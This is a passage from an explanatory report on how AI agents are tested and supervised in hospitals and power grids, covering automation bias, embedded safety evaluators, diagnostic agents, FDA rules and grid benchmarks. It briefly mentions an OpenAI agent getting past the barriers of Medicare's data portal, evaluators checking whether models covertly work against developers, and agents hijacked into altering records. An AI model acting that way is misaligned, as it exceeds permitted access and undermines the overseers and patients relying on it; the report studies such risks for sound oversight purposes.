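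Human approval also lets some errors through. If a hospital's agent proposed 1,000 actions a day and 2% were wrong, a reviewer who caught 80% of the 20 errors would miss 4, and one who caught half would miss 10. At 30 seconds each, the reviews would take more than eight hours a day, so a single reviewer would have little time for other work and would be unlikely to stay alert.

### Experiments on automation bias and fatigue

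Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice instead of checking it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) showed this bias in students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they had learned that the instruments were always correct.

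Experts are also susceptible to automation bias, though considerably less than novices. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

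Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If clerks behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of a better agent's errors. If a new model halved the hypothetical hospital's errors from 20 a day to 10, but the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, four errors a day would still get through.

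Fatigue seems to depend on both the number of checks and how repetitive they are. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Ancker and colleagues analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to reminders in their records system. Acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit, and fell further when reminders about the same patient were repeated, but overall workload had no clear effect. The study was observational, and clinicians may have been right to dismiss some reminders. Still, it suggests that operators should cut pointless approval requests before hiring more reviewers.

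None of these people were approving an AI agent's actions, so the size of each effect may differ for a booking clerk, but the direction is consistent enough to plan for. An operator can test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a proposal it knows is wrong, as airports do with images of fake weapons in luggage scans. Holding reviewers accountable may also help. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a follow-up experiment by Skitka and colleagues, found that students made fewer automation bias errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

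### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

A hospital could save time by having the clerk review only the 200 actions a day about which the agent is least confident. This helps only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong, a tendency measured by discrimination. On Princeton University's leaderboard, agents' discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The table applies both figures to the same hypothetical hospital, assuming that the reviewer catches 80% of the errors she sees and that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong actions.

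| Actions reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 200 at random | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| 200 least confident, discrimination 0.54 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 200 least confident, discrimination 0.75 | 11 | 9 | 11 |

At the low end of the range, using the agent's confidence to choose which actions to review is hardly better than picking them at random. Even at the high end, more than half the errors get through. With only 200 cases to read, the reviewer may catch a larger share of the errors in them, but she can't catch errors in cases she never sees. Confidence also doesn't measure consequences, so a person should still review a proposal to cancel an operation, even when the agent is confident.

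### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

Under graduated autonomy, an operator must decide when to give the agent more autonomy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend basing that decision on continuous evaluation, and reducing the agent's autonomy and access when it fails. They also recommend testing the agent at several levels of autonomy and with changes to its model, tools and access. The Directorate's July statement similarly ties greater autonomy to growing confidence and assurance.

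Neither document gives a maximum failure rate, a minimum number of trials or a duration for any stage. A single threshold would make little sense for both a clinic booking and a circuit breaker, so each operator has to set its own limits, ideally before the trial starts.

The share of proposals that reviewers reject can badly understate an agent's error rate. In the hypothetical hospital, where the true rate is 2%, the careful reviewer rejects 16 wrong proposals a day, which suggests a rate of 1.6%. The reviewer who catches half of the errors rejects 10, which suggests 1%. The agent therefore appears more accurate when the reviewer misses more errors. If reviewers tire over a three-month trial, the rejection rate will fall and the agent will appear to be improving.

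It is safer to start by having the agent propose bookings that it can't make, while clerks handle the same requests without seeing its proposals. Someone then compares the proposals with the clerks' bookings and investigates the differences. Automation bias doesn't affect the resulting error rate. If that rate is within the hospital's limit, the agent can make bookings with approval, and later make the easily reversible ones alone. Showing that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 error-free comparisons.

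Withdrawing autonomy should take less evidence than granting it. Suppose a hospital accepts an error rate of 2%, and staff check 300 randomly chosen actions each week. They would find 6 errors a week on average, and 12 or more in only about one week in 50, so 12 is a reasonable signal to bring back approval. However, if the true rate doubled to 4%, the sample would reach 12 in only about half of weeks, and the problem could easily continue for two weeks. For serious failures, such as opening the wrong patient's record, one case should be enough. The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, which avoids waiting for a weekly count or a meeting.

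### Evaluators inside the AI companies

A hospital can test its own agent but cannot examine how the developer trained the model. Since October 2026, two developers have let outside evaluators see more of that process. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

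Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. These terms are a clear improvement on those of an earlier review, which METR wrote using only Anthropic's internal risk report and which Anthropic had the right to block from publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company did not use that right or redact anything.

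OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each one's work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

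Transluce, the fourth assessor, gives the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. The nonprofit takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on requests for more access. OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That last restriction matters because both the Medicare and Hugging Face cases involved internal models. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

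Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it leaves customers unaware of the flaw.

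Critics think OpenAI has delivered less than it promised. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. She adds that apparently only two of the four may talk to employees, who in her view help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

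Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the technology.

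These assessments could help a hospital or utility choose a model, for instance by showing that one developer's tests regularly miss deception, but they can't establish that an agent is safe in the buyer's own systems. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The evaluators won't see the hospital's instructions, booking tool or tired reviewers, and an agent can still book the wrong type of visit even if its underlying model almost never deceives anyone.

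## How are agents tested and supervised in healthcare?

A hospital has to test an agent in its own systems, and how much testing it needs depends mostly on the consequences of a mistake.

| Use | A typical mistake | Status in the United States | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduling and billing | The wrong type of visit | Routine at some health systems | Often nobody until afterwards |
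| Patients' calls and messages | A worrying symptom doesn't reach a nurse | Moving from pilots into routine use | Staff, for the cases the agent passes on |
| Diagnosis support | A missed disease or a needless biopsy | Image readers and risk scores are common, but evidence for agents that run a whole investigation is mostly from simulations | A clinician decides |
| Orders and prescriptions | The wrong drug or dose | Agents log refill requests, and one state has piloted renewals without a doctor | A clinician, except in the pilot |

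The most widespread medical uses of AI, such as drafting notes and analyzing images, aren't agents. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* describes an earlier survey in which every health system surveyed was adopting ambient notes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Ninety percent had at least partly deployed AI for medical images. However, only 53% reported a high level of success with AI for documentation, and only 38% with software that predicts risks such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The American Hospital Association's *4 Health Systems Transforming Care with AI* (2026) reports that administrative uses are growing fastest.

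*The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that some hospital leaders, including technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Reid Health in Indiana, rule out certain uses of AI altogether. In the earlier survey, 77% of health systems called immature AI tools a significant barrier, and 47% mentioned financial concerns.

### How many hospitals run agents

Estimates of how many health organisations use agents range from 3% to 28%. The higher figure is from a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials, which Bettelheim (2026), in *Health care's emerging risk*, reported in October. In the survey, 28% said their organisation had agents in production, and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Separately, 72% said that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. (28 and 44 also add up to 72, but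 that is a coincidence.)

The security company Imprivata, which commissioned the survey, sells a product that limits and revokes agents' access to hospital systems, so it benefits when hospitals worry about unapproved agents. The 72% figure also covers "AI tools", which might include a doctor's use of an ordinary chatbot. The figure is therefore better evidence that hospitals don't control their staff's use of AI than that 72% of them have unapproved agents.

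The lower figure comes from *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI*, by two consultants, McHugh and Higley (2026). With 250 respondents, random sampling error is only about plus or minus six percentage points, so it can't explain the gap. The two figures probably measure different things, since definitions of an agent vary and a hospital with one agent in one clinic could reasonably answer yes or no. People who work on AI strategy may also be more likely to have agents to report.

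Many of the pilots may go no further for now. In *Healthcare struggles to scale AI past pilot stage* (Hughes, 2026), a Google Cloud executive says unpredictable costs and technical complexity are keeping projects at the pilot stage.

### An agent that investigates a case

The strongest published result for a clinical agent comes from a simulation. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). *Science* published a newer version of the study in October 2026.

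At the start of each case, the agent receives two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second AI model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it. If the agent orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because the reply "not available" would hint that the agent was on the wrong track. A third model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

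MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors. The first ranks the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses up to three tests that would best tell them apart. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, and the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little. The fifth checks the others' work for errors.

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes a patient with months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 on its own considered nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had a gastric bypass and ate little fruit, and it ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy.

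According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80.3% of 325 emergency department records. General doctors scored 36.1% on the difficult cases, for which they could consult reference works, and 46.8% on the emergency records. Without reference works, they scored 22% on the difficult cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

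The agent's lead is large, but the comparison favours it. The journal's cases are unusually hard, and a general doctor would normally refer such patients to specialists, whom the study didn't include. Reference works alone raised the doctors' score by 14 points, so a colleague's advice might have raised it further. On the emergency cases, which are more typical, the agent's lead was about 34 points instead of 47.

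The models' training data may also have included some of the journal's cases. To check for this, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, many of which were published after the models' training data ended. This check becomes less reliable with each newer model, because more of those cases could be in its training data.

The 2025 results show what the five roles added. Costs are estimates based on one health system's price list, plus $300 per visit.

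| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors without reference works | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, economical version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The model alone was far more accurate than the doctors. The five roles mainly reduced the number of tests it ordered, which cut the cost by about 70% with almost no change in accuracy. Ordering fewer tests also matters for patients, since some tests are painful or risky. The roles improved accuracy more with weaker models, and the average gain across developers was 11 points.

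The automatic marking seems sound. When doctors marked 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the AI judge on five, usually because it had been too strict. But the accuracy score doesn't show how serious the errors were. MAI-DxO got about 51 of the 304 difficult cases wrong. A diagnosis in the right general category with a major error gets a 3, and one that would probably lead to harmful care gets a 1, but both count as wrong. Every patient in the journal's cases also had a condition to diagnose, so those cases can't show how often the agent would send a healthy person for a biopsy.

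### From old records to real care

A separate study in *Science* used past emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers tested an OpenAI reasoning model on information from three points, from a patient's arrival to admission, according to The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*. In early emergency cases, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one about 67% of the time, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for doctors, according to Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. The medical reference service epocrates identifies the model as o1, which is now old, so current models may well do better. But doctors had already treated these patients, so o1's answers could not affect their care.

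In a less encouraging study from 2026, Rao and colleagues tested language models on five parts of clinical reasoning, including choosing tests and listing the diseases that could explain the symptoms. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the possible diseases. They tended to settle on one answer too early when the evidence was uncertain, and the researchers concluded that the models weren't ready to make clinical decisions on their own, according to M3 Global Research. MAI-DxO has a role designed to catch this mistake, so these findings don't necessarily conflict with its results. A hospital that gives a language model access to its ordering system without such a check would still be exposed to the mistake.

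Better software may not improve doctors' decisions either. In a clinical trial described in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. The software was not an agent, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent with a high score in a simulation will help patients. Doctors may ignore good advice or accept bad advice, as the experiments on automation bias found.

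Most research on clinical agents hasn't reached the trial stage. Much of it is still the technical validation that Ardic describes, which shows that a system gives the expected output on prepared cases but not whether using it would help patients. Old records are a poor substitute for a trial because of confounding.

Trials that measure outcomes are slow partly because serious errors are uncommon. Suppose doctors seriously misdiagnose 5% of patients and an agent could reduce this to 4%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The developer might replace the model before the trial finished.

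As a smaller next step, Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients interact with MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently, though it has given no start date. According to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the study will test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. If the doctors don't see the agent's assessments, the comparison will avoid automation bias. The study would show how often the agent and the doctors disagree, but someone would still have to establish who was right.

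### When software becomes a medical device

The European Union has its own rules for high-risk AI. In the United States, oversight depends mainly on whether the software counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. That depends largely on what the maker intends the software to do, so a general chatbot doesn't become a device just because a doctor asks it about a rash.

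The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for a hospital's administration, including billing and appointment schedules. The knee patient's agent is therefore not a medical device as long as it only books visits. Software that supports clinical decisions is also excluded, but only if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
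- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

An agent can easily fail these conditions. One that questions patients in a waiting room and advises them directly fails the third, as does one that places an order by itself, because it isn't making a recommendation to anyone. The fourth is the hardest to judge, because an agent's written reasons may not be what led to its recommendation, even if a doctor can check them against the patient's record. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

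If the software is a medical device, the FDA's requirements depend on its risk. Most AI devices have reached the market after their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. This route suits a new program for reading chest X-rays better than an agent that investigates symptoms, orders tests and adjusts treatment, because there may be no similar product to compare the agent with.

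A maker normally needs new clearance for a software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan in advance. In the plan, the maker lists the intended changes, describes how it will test each one and assesses the risks. After approval, it can make those changes without a new application.

This kind of plan works well for a narrow change, such as retraining an image reader to handle a new scanner. Writing one is harder for an agent that runs on another company's language model. The maker could commit to rerunning its tests when a new model arrives, but two models with similar test scores can behave quite differently under attack or when a tool fails. The maker would have to test the agent under those conditions too, or keep the old model for as long as the supplier offers it.

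### Who tests everything else

Hospitals have to do their own checks on software outside the FDA's rules, and many aren't equipped to. IHA's *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms* reports that more than 90% of health systems use AI from outside suppliers, but only 44% have a dedicated platform for testing it before introducing it. The figures appear to come from the same research as Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, which adds that 63% of health systems lack an advanced framework for their AI strategy. A hospital without a testing platform may still test its agents, for instance on a copy of its booking system, but will probably find it harder to repeat the tests after every update.

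In 2024, Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm used in patient care, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2025). By validation he meant finding out whether the software improves patients' health, which requires following patients over time.

Rules for supervision are also incomplete. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that, among surveyed clinicians who knew their organisation had AI policies, 51% knew of a list of approved and unapproved tools and 35% knew of guidelines for checking the accuracy of output. Only 22% of them said the policies divided responsibilities between clinicians and AI tools. Wolters Kluwer sells software to hospitals, and clinicians may not know every policy that exists. But a policy does little good if the clinician who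 has to approve an agent's proposals doesn't know what she is responsible for checking.

### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic could renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state ran it under a programme that relaxes certain rules for AI trials. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs that patients were already taking, and excluded controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The software was meant to pass uncertain cases to a doctor, and doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could act alone.

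These safeguards follow the idea of graduated autonomy and, unlike most official guidance, include a number, 250 renewals. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, 250 renewals without a mistake would support an error rate below 1.2%, or up to 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. Whether this is acceptable depends on the drug, since the wrong antihistamine will probably not cause serious harm but an unsuitable blood thinner could kill the patient.

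Doctronic also reported that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four, but those cases were not renewals. The main danger in a renewal is that something has changed since a doctor last saw the patient, such as her kidney function or whether she is pregnant. If the record is out of date and the patient doesn't mention the change, the software and a doctor reading the same record could agree and both be wrong.

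A state's permission doesn't settle whether the FDA should treat such software as a device. Software that renews a prescription by itself appears to fail the fourth condition, because no professional reviews the basis for the renewal.

ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, wants to take agents through the FDA's process. Its ADVOCATE programme, also announced in January, aims to develop agents that care for people with heart disease around the clock, and another agent to supervise them. The supervisory agent could help when no cardiologist is watching, such as overnight, though less so if it ran on the same model as the agents it supervised.

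### The meeting agent in Ontario

An agent can breach patients' privacy without accessing their medical records, as a case in Canada shows. In 2024, a transcription agent made by Otter joined an online meeting of doctors at an Ontario hospital through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients, then emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation. Some of them no longer worked at the hospital, according to Bettelheim.

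Otter's software arguably wasn't fully an agent, because it may have followed a fixed sequence of joining the meeting, transcribing it and sending a summary. It worked as intended, but an old invitation gave it access to a confidential conversation and an outdated list of recipients. Strict permissions in the records system would have made no difference. The hospital could have prevented the breach by removing former staff from the invitation and requiring someone to admit each participant. Once the email had gone out, the hospital could ask recipients to delete the summary but couldn't undo the disclosure to those who had read it.

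Hospitals will soon have to deal with more agents they didn't install, because patients are likely to use their own to make appointments. Nabile Safdar, Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, thinks health systems must either block these agents or build their own (Bruce, 2026, *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling*). Blocking them could be difficult, because a patient's agent might know her date of birth and address and so could pass the usual identity check. The hospital would have no easy way to tell whether she had asked the agent to cancel her operation.

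### Staff shortages against the risks

The case for wider use is strongest where care is scarce. Nick Olson, chief financial officer of Sanford Health in South Dakota, expects AI to help especially in rural America, where staff shortages are worse. Becker's Hospital Review's *73 executives reveal AI’s role in shaping business decisions* quotes him as saying that his organisation "cannot fear innovation". His argument deserves weight even though he is an executive with savings to make. Patients who would otherwise wait three months for care could be better off with an agent, even if it makes a few more mistakes than a good doctor.

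Chief medical and nursing officers at large health systems are less convinced, and told Dyrda (2026), in *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold*, that investment is running ahead of strategic discipline. They aren't necessarily opposed to AI, which 81% of doctors use by one count (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). A doctor can sensibly use AI to draft her notes, which she reads before signing, and still object to an agent that changes her orders.

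Security specialists worry mainly about access. Bettelheim reports their concern that an agent with broad access to records, billing and messages could remove information, change passwords or alter doctors' orders, either on its own or because an outsider had hijacked it. The case of the OpenAI agent that got past the barriers of Medicare's health-data portal adds to that worry. Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, recommends credentials that let an agent do one task for a limited time. The advice is sound, though Imprivata sells such credentials.

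Rural hospitals have the most to gain from agents but may be the least able to supervise them. A hospital with too few nurses to answer the phone probably also has too few to check an agent's work, and it may have no security team. These hospitals would be safest starting with bookings and reminders, which staff can correct later, and buying agents that a larger hospital has already tested with similar patients and software. Some states are using federal rural health money to deploy more AI, and Utah and Missouri are also giving attention to risk management and security training.

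## How are agents tested and supervised in energy?

A power grid can fail within seconds, so there may be far less time to correct a mistake than there is with a hospital booking. Supply has to match demand at every moment because the wires store almost no electricity. If power stations produce too little, the frequency of the current drops. If it drops far enough, some stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse. Every line and transformer also has a limit on how much power it can carry before it overheats. Unlike a booking rule, this limit is physical, and nobody can make an exception to it.

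The most dangerous conditions tend to be unfamiliar. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) gives the example of the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when demand reached 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 for a typical winter peak and 67 for an extreme one. A model trained on ordinary winters would have had little relevant data. Even regular weather can set off many alarms in a control room.

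### Surviving the loss of any one component

Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one major component, such as a line, transformer or generator. Suppose two identical parallel lines supply a city, each rated for 100 MW and carrying 60 MW. If lightning knocks out one line, all 120 MW moves to the other almost instantly, overloading it by 20 MW.

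The second line is now 20% over its rating. Many lines can tolerate that for a short time, which gives the operator a few minutes to respond. If the overload lasts, the line may sag into a tree, or protective equipment may disconnect it. In a larger network, the power then moves to other lines and may overload them too, which is how one fault can black out a region. To follow the rule, the operator has to keep the combined flow on the two lines at or below 100 MW while both are working.

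Maintenance makes this harder. Three such lines carrying 60 MW each would pass, because losing one would leave 90 MW on each of the others. But if a crew takes one line out for repairs, the remaining two already carry 90 MW each, and losing one of them would put 180 MW on the last. An outage request with the wrong date could hide this problem.

### The operational-technology principles

The main official guidance on AI near physical equipment is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies. The guidance is voluntary and sets out four principles.

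| Principle | What the agencies recommend |
| --- | --- |
| Understand AI | Learn its risks, train staff to check its output against other sensors, and keep up their manual skills |
| Consider AI use in operational technology | Ask first whether established technology would do the job, and control what vendors can access and change |
| Establish governance and assurance | Assign responsibilities, test away from live equipment, and set thresholds for going back to a system without AI |
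| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Log inputs and outputs, involve people in critical decisions, and plan for the AI to fail |

One of the agencies' concerns is model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate because conditions no longer match its training data. For example, a model might learn a turbine's normal vibration before the plant replaces the bearings. It could then raise false alarms or treat a real fault as normal. The agencies recommend checking models continuously and defining safe operating limits for the equipment, so that staff can tell when a model has drifted.

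They also worry that someone could manipulate an AI system into bypassing safety measures. Even without an attacker, false alarms can distract operators and lead them into further mistakes.

The document says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible data. It doesn't rule out other uses in a utility. The agencies use a common scheme that sorts a company's systems into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the business network at levels 4 and 5. They place language models and agents mostly at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, and simpler predictive models at levels 0 to 3.

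The agencies advise operators to limit an AI system's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also warn that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of some equipment, and that older equipment often lacks standard data formats. A person can't approve an action that has to happen within a tenth of a second, so this advice probably keeps language models out of the fastest controls.

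If the AI fails, the process should return to conventional automation or manual operation. Manual operation works only if staff still know how to run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills. They also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system permanent access to it. An agent outside the network couldn't open a valve itself, though it could still give an operator bad advice.

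The guidance is less precise about numbers. In its hypothetical example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The agencies also acknowledge that international AI standards mostly cover office IT, and that nobody knows whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology.

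### Pilots by grid operators and utilities

Most of the named projects involve planning, forecasting or paperwork, where engineers have time to find mistakes. California's outage-review agents, for example, start work without being prompted but only give advice.

Several other projects concern interconnection, the process of studying whether a new power station or data centre can safely join the grid. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working on machine learning for this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM, the largest US grid operator, and the utility Duke Energy have had some success using AI to streamline parts of the process. A bad study could be expensive, but engineers can usually review it long before anyone switches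 on the new equipment.

Forecasting has less protection against errors. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on AI-driven forecasts, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. If a forecast of the next evening's demand is too low, the utility may have too few power stations ready.

Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools that support grid operators in real time. Such tools can start by making recommendations, as in ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), which describes machine learning as a way to help operators decide faster.

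Utilities that want to give an agent more freedom will need good records of what it has done. An expert quoted by Wilden said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

### Searching for dangerous failures

Published tests of agents on power-system work use simulated grids. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test grid with 39 connection points and 46 lines and transformers. Checking the loss of each line or transformer alone (N-1) would take 46 calculations, but the agents had to search 1,035 possible double failures for dangerous ones. Each agent had tools that ranked all the pairs by rough estimates. It could run an exact check on only 80 pairs and then had to report the 20 worst. The researchers repeated the task on eight versions of the grid with different demand and generation.

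| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs reported, with an exact check |
| --- | --- |
| Checking pairs of heavily loaded lines first | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R | 2% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1% |

GPT-5.5 could have matched the best method by checking the first 80 pairs in the ranking of heavily loaded lines, which was one of its tools. Its results also varied widely between versions of the grid. Command-R found 13% of the worst pairs but submitted a report in only one of the eight runs, so an operator would have seen almost none of those pairs.

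The agents also had a tool for shifting generation between power stations to reduce the danger, but none of the language models used it. Using it might not have helped much, since a fixed procedure that did so reduced the violations by only about 8%.

Mylonas and colleagues are most concerned about false-safe conclusions, in which an agent treats a dangerous situation as safe without evidence. The form of the report can contribute to this, because the researchers class 52 pairs as dangerous but ask for only 20. Even a perfect agent would leave out 32, and an operator who assumed that unlisted pairs were safe would be wrong about those 32. The simulation also ignores voltage limits, so it would miss some dangers on a real grid.

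### Tasks with fewer choices

Agents did much better when they had a narrow task and clear feedback. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a computer model of a solar plant whose control settings were so aggressive that it failed all eight required tests. An agent could change four settings and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten runs, usually on the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

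Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The surrounding software also blocked changes to any setting other than the four permitted ones. This is a sensible protection, but it means the test can't show whether the agents would have kept to those four by themselves.

In a second task, agents ranked ten short circuits by severity, simulated the three they considered worst and tested equipment that might stabilise the grid. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the whole task correctly in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, and Haiku 4.5 in seven. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, never succeeded, mainly because it couldn't operate the simulator.

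The results show why an agent shouldn't rely on the intuition that more equipment always makes the grid more stable. In the worst case, installing a stabilising machine at one point cut the severity score from 1 to about 0.08. Adding a second machine at another point made the grid much less stable, raising the score back to 0.93, and the agents discovered this only by simulating it.

The fastest agents took almost six minutes, which is quick for an engineering study but far longer than the 160-millisecond short circuit that made the grid unstable.

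### Wrong numbers, and who should calculate them

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers more of the field, with 41 types of small engineering problem. A program recalculates the physics of each answer and ignores the agent's explanation, because an agent can argue persuasively for an impossible result. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, gave a workable answer to 40 of the 41 published problems and to all 41 newly generated ones.

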